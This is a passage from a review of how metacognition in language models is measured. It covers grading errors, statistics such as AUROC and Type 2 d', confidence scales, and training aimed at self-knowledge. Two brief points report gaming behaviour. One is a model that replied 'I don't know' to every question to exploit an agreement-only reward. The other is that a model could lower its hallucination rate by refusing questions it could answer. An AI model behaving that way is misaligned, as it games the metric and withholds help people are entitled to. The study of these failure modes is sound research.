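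Something similar probably happened to Mistral. Averaging Cacioli's results for history, arts, geography and science gives these values for metacognitive information:

| Model | Original grades | Corrected grades |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Mistral drops from first place to third, while the other models barely move. Cacioli attributes much of the original pattern to a scorer that penalised the most verbose model, which these figures suggest was Mistral. The correct answers that the scorer rejected probably had low token probability, because reclassifying high-confidence answers as correct would have raised Mistral's score.

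The corrected scorer still rejects some right answers. When people graded another 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of those the scorer had rejected were right, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Small differences between models in the third version could therefore change again.

Grading errors also affected the battery in which models kept or withdrew their answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, found that 83 of the 168 answers marked wrong in its free-text help-seeking task were correct. For example, the scorer rejected "(1+√5)/2" because the key was "golden ratio". It also accepted 2.7141 where the key was 2.7183. The test software also logged 71 refusals by DeepSeek R1 as answers that R1 kept and bet on, which made R1 seem to trust its errors more than its correct answers. The original help-seeking scores are therefore unreliable.

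### Random errors and shared biases

Grading errors do less harm when they are random. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* derives the effect of reversing each grade with probability *p*:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

With 10% of grades reversed, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every score moves towards 0.5, but models keep their order if the share of grades reversed is the same for all of them. If the share differs, even random errors can reverse a comparison. A model with a true AUROC of 0.80 and 20% of its grades reversed would score 0.68, while a model with a true AUROC of 0.75 and 5% reversed would score 0.725. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is riskier than scoring one, because a correction for grading errors may suit one model better than another.

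A bias that affects both the grades and the confidence signal is worse, because it can raise a score as well as lower it. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved this in general in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, then tested seven grading methods on four models and four datasets. As a check, they used answer length as a confidence signal. Length was competitive with real confidence methods when grading was based on overlap in wording or general similarity of meaning, but it came last when a language model did the grading.

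Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge, because these judges agreed best with human graders on 450 answers. They also recommend checking the judge against people on each new task. If the same model supplies both the grades and the confidence, its mistakes may appear in both and inflate the score. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) avoids this problem by generating questions with a program, so the correct answers are certain. This method works well for calculations but less well for testing a model's knowledge of the world.

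### What four models can establish

Even with perfect grading, Cacioli's correlation of −1.00 would have been weak evidence about language models in general. Four models can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If accuracy and metacognitive information were unrelated, every order would be equally likely, with these results:

| Rank correlation | Orders that produce it | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
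| Exactly −1.00 | 1 of 24 | 4.2% |
| −1.00 or 1.00 | 2 of 24 | 8.3% |
| −0.80 or lower | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| At least 0.80 in either direction | 8 of 24 | 33.3% |

A researcher who hadn't predicted the direction in advance could not reach the usual 5% significance threshold, even with a perfect correlation. The 224,000 answers make each model's estimate more precise but don't increase the number of models.

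The perfect correlation also depended on a gap of about five questions in 5,000. In the second version, Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA was 42.7% and Llama-3-Base's was 42.8%. Reversing those two would have changed the correlation to −0.80. Cacioli reported that the order of the models held on Natural Questions, but the two Llama models had swapped places in metacognitive information.

The findings that held after the correction are mostly about the four models themselves. Gemma-2's confidence was the least informative on both datasets, and the best model on TriviaQA scored about twice as high as Gemma-2. Raising the temperature reduced every model's accuracy, but between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 it changed metacognitive information by less than 0.03 in three of the models and by 0.10 in Llama-3-Base.

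Confidence also remained useful in practice. When Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, Llama-3-Base's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma-2's rose from 62.7% to 80.1%. Llama-3-Base gained more, but Gemma-2 was still more accurate.

### Round numbers and missing numbers

When models rate their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they use few of the 101 possible values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on exam questions, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common accounted for 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right.

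Changing the rating scale changed the reported M-ratio. On a scale from 0 to 20, LLaMA-4-Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and GPT-5.2's rose from 0.92 to 0.95. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's fell to 0.69. Models also still tended to give round numbers on unusual scales. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five.

These M-ratios have the same fault as Cacioli's first version, because Dai and Wang calculate both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence against correctness. Their meta-d' is closer to an ordinary Type 2 d', and it also depends on a fixed threshold. They convert every rating to a position between 0 and 1 and count those above 0.9 (or, in a second analysis, 0.95) as high confidence. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the standard scale but 35 ÷ 40 = 0.875 on the scale from 60 to 100. At the 0.9 threshold, a model that wrote "95"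 on both scales would therefore move from high confidence to low. This conversion may cause some of the decline on the narrower scale.

The choice of confidence threshold can change the result. Cacioli checked whether 33 models ever gave low confidence to their errors on MMLU exam questions. Most models failed with a threshold of 50 because nearly all their ratings were above it, but most passed with a threshold of 90 or 95.

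One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If a model assigns 60% probability to writing "90" and 40% to writing "70", the weighted rating is 82 instead of 90. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that weighting the digits by their token probabilities gave finer ratings. It also gave a 2.3-point improvement on a measure of how accuracy rises as low-confidence answers are left out, without extra computation to run the model.

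Some numbers in a dataset may not come from the model. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, first reported that GPT-oss-120B's confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530. But the software had failed to find a confidence rating in 980 of the model's 1,500 responses and had filled in 50 for each. On most of the remaining responses, which had real ratings, the AUROC was 0.800.

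### Signals and prompts

Kim and Kang's comparison of stated confidence with token probability, described earlier, shows how much the prompt can matter. Across five models and four datasets, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. For the same answers, token probability scored 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, the choice of prompt changed which signal was better, by more than sampling error could explain.

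The change came mainly from the instruction. Moving the word "Answer:" within the prompt made little difference. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to turn stated confidence's lead of 0.153 into a deficit of 0.019. An evaluator who reports only that "the prompt did not ask for confidence" therefore omits a detail that can change the result.

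The wording of an answer also affects a model's stated confidence in it. On TriviaQA, Kim and Kang gave models two accepted versions of a correct answer, the main one and an alternative. Where the versions differed, stated confidence was 15 points higher for the main one. Across the datasets, it was only about 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

Model rankings may also depend on which signal is used to measure metacognition. Cacioli compared 20 models on two tests, one using their decisions to keep or withdraw an answer and the other using their stated confidence on MMLU. The rank correlation between the models' AUROC scores on the two tests was 0.00. The tests also used different questions, so either the questions or the signals could explain the lack of correlation.

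### Subjects and compression

Pooling subjects can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 across all the MMLU questions in Cacioli's atlas. Its AUROC was 0.889 in applied and professional subjects but 0.485 in natural science, where its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

However, most individual profiles like this are unreliable. Cacioli divided MMLU into six subject groups, and half of the resulting scores were based on 20 or fewer errors. When he split the questions into random halves and compared each model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, the typical correlation between halves was only 0.16. The pooled scores were more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models. A model can therefore have a repeatable pooled AUROC and still be weak in one subject, but its score for that subject may be mostly noise.

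The average over 33 models is more dependable. Confidence was most informative in applied and professional subjects (AUROC 0.750) and least informative in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). In the corrected four-model study, science and technology was also the weakest area for every model. The study's second version listed arts and literature as every model's strongest area, but only because Cacioli had left pop culture and sport out of the table.

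People often compress a model by storing its internal numbers at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller computer, and this can affect subject scores too. On the same 3,000 questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's M-ratio for arts and literature was 0.61 in the compressed version and 1.54 in the 16-bit version, but the order of the four subjects by AUROC didn't change. The comparison applies the M-ratio in the way that Cacioli later rejected, so the instability probably comes from the statistic, and the result doesn't establish that compression harms metacognition.

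Cacioli ran all four models in compressed form and argues that compression preserves the order of their confidence scores. The compressed models' accuracy rose with confidence, but only a comparison with the uncompressed models would show whether compression changed the order.

### Why very accurate models are hard to measure

A very accurate model makes so few errors that, as noted earlier, its Type 2 d' is hard to estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's trivia results show how large the uncertainty is. At 93% accuracy, 1,000 questions would yield about 70 errors. With Claude's hit rate of 0.844 and false-alarm rate of 0.525, the standard error of the false-alarm rate would be

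√(0.525 × 0.475 ÷ 70) = 0.060

Dividing this by the height of the standard normal curve at *z*(0.525), which is 0.398, converts it to the units of Type 2 d' and gives 0.15. The hit rate is based on 930 right answers and contributes only 0.05, so the standard error of d' is √(0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.16. Claude's d' of 0.95 would have a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 1.26, which runs from low to better than moderate.

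The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy, with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

| Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 questions | Standard error of false-alarm rate | Standard error of d' | 95% interval for d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.022 | 0.09 | 0.78 to 1.12 |
| 93% | 70 | 0.060 | 0.16 | 0.64 to 1.26 |
| 98% | 20 | 0.112 | 0.28 | 0.39 to 1.51 |

Comparing two accurate models is harder still. Claude's d' was 0.27 higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, but with 1,000 questions per model, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.26. Researchers would need nearly 4,000 questions per model for the difference to be twice its standard error.

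Grading mistakes also distort the measurement more when real errors are rare. Suppose a model answers 930 of 1,000 questions correctly and the scorer wrongly rejects 2% of those correct answers. The scorer then records about 19 correct answers as errors alongside the 70 real ones, so about one in five recorded errors is a correct answer.

It also takes many errors to show that a model almost never doubts its wrong answers. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli draws this conclusion only if the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers and the 95% interval lies entirely above 90%. A model that keeps every wrong answer needs at least 35 errors to qualify. One that keeps exactly 95% needs 139, which would take about 2,000 questions at 93% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but the interval extended down to 80%, so Cacioli classified the result as indeterminate.

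### Checks before comparing models

Evaluators should check the grading first, because the other checks depend on it.

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The scorer rejects wordy answers | Have people grade a sample from each model without knowing which model wrote it, and compare the scorer's miss rates. Then use answer length as the confidence signal. If its AUROC is much higher with the scorer's grades than with the human ones, the scorer is biased. |
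| The software fills in missing ratings | Count the missing ratings and search the original responses for any suspiciously common number. |
| The model uses only a few ratings | List the most common ratings, then repeat the test on a scale from 0 to 20 and compare AUROC as well as d'. |
| The result depends on the signal or prompt | Keep the answers fixed and try a second signal and a second wording. Publish the full prompts. |
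| Pooling hides a weak subject | Report AUROC and the number of errors for each subject, and check that random halves of the questions give similar results. |
| Compression changes the result | Run the same questions on the uncompressed model and compare AUROC. |
| The model makes too few errors | Choose the length of the test from the expected number of errors, and report an interval for d'. |
| The study has too few models | Calculate how often chance alone would produce a correlation as strong, then test the claim on new models. |

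## Do more accurate models know themselves better?

Studies that measure both accuracy and metacognition across several models reach different conclusions. Wang and colleagues found that the more capable of three models also had better metacognition. Petrova, Burden and Wynne report in *MetaLoop* that accuracy does not predict metacognitive ability. Oliveira (2026) found a positive but very uncertain correlation in *The Metacognitive Probe*. Cacioli reported an inverse relationship in four models but has since withdrawn that finding.

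Two more studies used Type 2 AUROC. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested models in English and 16 African languages. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compared five GPT models. The table also includes Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw battery and the ten models that Park and colleagues tested before giving any of them self-knowledge training.

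| Study | Models | Measure | Corrects for accuracy? | Relationship with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B | DMC | Yes | More capable models score higher |
| Petrova and colleagues | 12 frontier models | Seven tasks on monitoring, action and feedback | Not specified | Accuracy "does not predict" metacognition |
| Oliveira | 8 frontier models | Average of four task scores | No | 0.64 with MMLU |
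| Cacioli | 20 models | Withdraw delta | No | 0.16 |
| Park and colleagues | 7 open and 3 commercial models | Type 2 d' | No | 0.76 (calculated from the published results) |
| Grimbly | 10 open models, 287 model-language pairs | Type 2 AUROC | Only in a separate analysis | Both rise together |
| *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* | 5 GPT models | Type 2 AUROC | No | No steady trend |

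### Comparing models with each other

DMC is the only measure in the table that corrects for accuracy by design, but the models tested are so old that the result is now mostly of historical interest. Averaged over eight datasets and three methods of obtaining confidence, GPT-4 scored 0.549, GPT-3.5 scored 0.484 and LLaMA2 scored 0.321. The order was the same with each method, though three models would line up in order of ability by chance one time in six. The method also mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4 scored 0.36 when it stated its confidence directly, slightly below the 0.38 that LLaMA2 scored when confidence was measured by agreement between its repeated answers.

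Petrova and colleagues gave the same seven tasks to 12 models and 460 people. Models with high accuracy routinely approved their own errors, and only one model combined good calibration with sensible betting. People also failed to act on their own uncertainty, but they were too averse to losses, while the models were overconfident. People were clearly better than the models only at noticing that a question needed clarification. The researchers report their conclusion about accuracy without a correlation coefficient. With 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, so "does not predict" could mean anything from no relationship to a moderate one.

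Oliveira's correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.93, and he draws no conclusion from it. The score behind it is also partly a measure of accuracy. In two of its four tasks, models look for flaws in arguments or worked solutions, which doesn't involve confidence. A third uses the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as well-judged confidence. Only the fourth, with 24 questions, measures how closely confidence follows correctness. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between that task and the overall score is about 0.01, so the overall ranking doesn't show which models' confidence follows correctness best.

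Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the eight models on the 24-question task (88 out of 100) and lowest on the Brier task (41). In the Brier task it gave 100% confidence to eleven of its twelve answers and 95% to the other, but the scorer marked four wrong. At least one of those four was right, a list of Nobel laureates that the scorer rejected because Flash had included a middle initial. Penalties for flat confidence also lowered Flash's score, but without them it would still have scored only 60, against 88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two tasks used different rating scales (1 to 10 and 0 to 100), which may explain some of the difference between Flash's results.

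### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Servajean and Servajean calculated Type 2 AUROC and the M-ratio from the same answers and ratings. The rank correlation with Type 1 sensitivity was 0.9 for AUROC but only about 0.4 for the M-ratio, so the link between ability and self-knowledge looks much stronger when measured with AUROC.

The correlation of 0.76 in Park and colleagues' data has the same problem, because Type 2 d' also tends to rise with accuracy. There are still large exceptions. Qwen2.5-14B had a d' of 0.90, close to GPT 5.2's 0.94, although its accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% for GPT 5.2. Qwen1.5-14B, an older model of the same size, had a d' of only 0.21.

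Grimbly's study shows how question difficulty produces this pattern. On translated exam questions, the AUROC of token probability averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was also much lower. Grimbly then kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. The gap in AUROC almost disappeared, because the models' confidence also predicted correctness poorly on hard English questions.

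The fall in accuracy did not cause this by itself. Discarding correct English answers at random also lowers accuracy, but it leaves the AUROC gap unchanged. The gap depends on which questions remain, so matching accuracy can mislead. When Grimbly instead compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap came back, but accuracy in the African languages was still lower at almost every level of difficulty. The models' confidence may be weaker in those languages, or the questions may be harder for the models there. Either way, the result is bad for users, because a model that had to keep to its English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

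AUROC also can't be calculated for a model that makes no errors, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 answered all 108 scored questions correctly, so its AUROC was undefined, although its average confidence was only 79%. Among the other four models, GPT-5 had the highest AUROC (0.919), but GPT-4.1-nano (0.873) had a higher AUROC than the more accurate GPT-4.1-mini (0.786). Differences of this size are not very reliable with so few questions.

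Some of the studies may not disagree. Cacioli's correlation of 0.16 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.6, which overlaps heavily with Oliveira's interval. Neither study rules out a moderate positive relationship.

Models in the same family have more in common, so comparing them should help. On a 90-item task in Cacioli's battery, the withdraw delta rose with size from 17 to 28 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, fell from 30 to 11 in the Qwen family, and stayed at about 17 or 18 in Gemma. Cacioli concludes that no single trend with size holds for every family. The Qwen decline seems unreliable, however, because the three models averaged 29.5, 23.1 and 31.2 points across five tasks, in order of size, and the largest is a specialised coding model. Ackerman finds increasingly strong evidence of metacognition in models released since early 2024, but release date is only a rough proxy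 for accuracy.

### The newest models

There appear to be no published M-ratios, Type 2 d' values or metacognitive information scores for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The available figures measure something less specific.

The closest figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. According to Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

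When the benchmark launched, the leaders on accuracy and hallucination rate also differed. Grok 4 was the most accurate model, and Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This doesn't prove that accuracy and self-knowledge are separate, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing questions it could have answered. Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and gives 20 wrong answers to the rest. If it answers everything it knows, its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 500 questions it didn't get right, or 4%. If it answers only 100 of the questions it knows and declines the other 400, the rate falls to 20 out of 900, or 2.2%. Frequent refusals may explain why such a small model came third.

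*AgentTime* (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. The models wrote programs and then estimated how well they would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their estimates had little relationship to their actual scores. Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

The apparent shift from overconfidence to modesty may partly reflect a difference in method, because the older models gave their estimates in the same turn as the work and Opus 5 gave its in a separate turn. High scores also leave little room for overestimation. Opus 5 predicted 86% for runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On one task that went badly, two of the tested models each predicted about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. These differences between predicted and actual scores are not corrected for accuracy, so they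 reflect bias more than sensitivity.

### Changing metacognition while accuracy stays fixed

Models that differ in accuracy usually also differ in size, training data and answering style, any of which could affect a metacognition score. An experiment that changes one model's metacognition but not its accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that the two can vary independently than a comparison between models.

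Yax and colleagues kept accuracy fixed by training a copy of each model to predict how accurate the original was on each question. The original's answers could not change, so better answers can't explain the large improvement in confidence estimates described earlier. But the better estimates came from the copy, which could no longer answer questions after training, so the method is closer to adding a monitor than to improving the model that answers.

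Park and colleagues trained the answering model itself, with the same pairs of separate questions that they used in their tests. The reward depended on both replies:

| | Says Yes, it knows | Says No |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

A simpler reward would give one point whenever the self-report matched the result, but the easiest way to get full marks would then be to answer every question wrongly and always say No. When Park and colleagues tried this reward, the model did almost that, replying "I don't know" to every factual question. Smaller training steps made the problem less extreme, but accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%.

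The combined reward adds a point for a right answer, so a wrong answer never earns more than a right one with the same self-report. But a model can still take a shortcut by always saying No, which earns exactly one point per question however accurate the model is. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged slightly less, at 0.96 (its accuracy plus its raw agreement). After training, it averaged 1.11. With its original accuracy and perfect self-knowledge, it would have averaged 1.43.

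The training method is an evolution strategy, which improves a model by trial and error. In each of 750 rounds, the researchers made 32 copies of the model and added small random changes to all their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. They scored each copy on 256 examples, then updated the model:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised reward × random change)

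Here α controls the size of the step. The update moves the model towards changes that earned above-average rewards and away from those that earned below-average rewards. Park and colleagues chose this method because the reward depends on two separate conversations, which they argue standard training handles poorly. However, GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, produced much of the same improvement.

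| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Type 2 d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% |
| Evolution strategy, reward for right answers only | 0.24 | 44.2% |
| Evolution strategy, reward for agreement only (smaller steps) | 0.65 | 35.7% |
| Calibration training | 0.43 | 41.8% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% |
| Evolution strategy, combined reward | 0.93 | 41.9% |

The combined reward raised d' the most while accuracy fell by one point, so higher accuracy can't explain the gain. In the published figures, the gain came from a drop in the model's false-alarm rate from 0.50 to 0.23, while its hit rate stayed at 0.58. The model said "I know" less often for questions it got wrong and just as often for questions it got right.

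The jump in d' probably exaggerates how much the model learned about correctness. Before training, its probability of saying Yes already separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.672. If confidence is normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to a d' of about 0.63, compared with 0.20 from its plain Yes or No replies. After training, the AUROC was 0.751, which corresponds to a d' of 0.96. By this estimate, less than half of the improvement was new information about correctness. The rest was already present in the model's probabilities but not reflected in its replies.

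Qwen2.5-3B had a similar gain, with d' rising from 0.29 to 1.02, but its accuracy also rose, from 35.7% to 51.2%, which makes the gain harder to attribute to metacognition. Before training, the 3B model was less accurate than the smaller 1.5B model, which suggests that its score understated its knowledge. Training may have taught it to answer in a form that the scorer accepted. Its accuracy rose by a similar amount on FreebaseQA, which it had not trained on, and this fits a change in answer format better than newly learned facts. If the scorer had been rejecting correct answers because of their form, fixing that alone could have raised d'.

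GRPO raised the 3B model's d' from 0.29 to 0.87, while accuracy fell from 35.7% to 35.0%. Most of the improvement in d' was therefore possible without any gain in accuracy.

This evidence has a gap because the trained model may not give the same answers as the original, even if its overall accuracy is the same. Training changes the weights that produce both the answers and the self-reports. The model's d' could therefore rise because its answers became more predictable, for instance if it got more easy questions right and more hard ones wrong. Researchers could check this by comparing the trained model's self-reports with the original model's answers.

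### The "I don't know" test

A model might learn to respond well to only one particular question about its knowledge. To test this, Park and colleagues dropped that question and instead added an instruction to the factual one, telling the model to just return "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They had never used this prompt in training. They counted "I don't know" as a No and any other response as a Yes, then measured how often this matched the result.

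| Model | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.8% | 83.1% |

The gains in the three smaller models suggest that the training affected more than the response to one prompt. But these are gains in raw agreement, which can rise simply because a model answers "I don't know" more often. The 1.5B model's accuracy with this prompt fell from 38.2% to 35.5%, which would happen if the model had started declining some questions it could answer. Calculating Type 2 d' for this test would show how much of the gain came from better self-knowledge.

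Park and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which requires the original result, the Yes or No, and the response to the new prompt to agree. Scores rose from 31% to 46% in the 1.5B model and from 29% to 60% in the 3B model. The trained 1.5B model would have scored higher, at 58%, by claiming ignorance every time. The 3B model did better than it could have with any fixed response, which would have scored at most 51%.

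The improvement carried over less well to reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, training on trivia raised d' from 0.08 to 0.22 in the 1.5B model and from 0.19 to 0.53 in the 7B model. The models had to judge whether they would solve a problem before they started on it. Park and colleagues point out that people can often tell at once whether they know a fact, but may have to start working on a problem before they can tell whether they will solve it.
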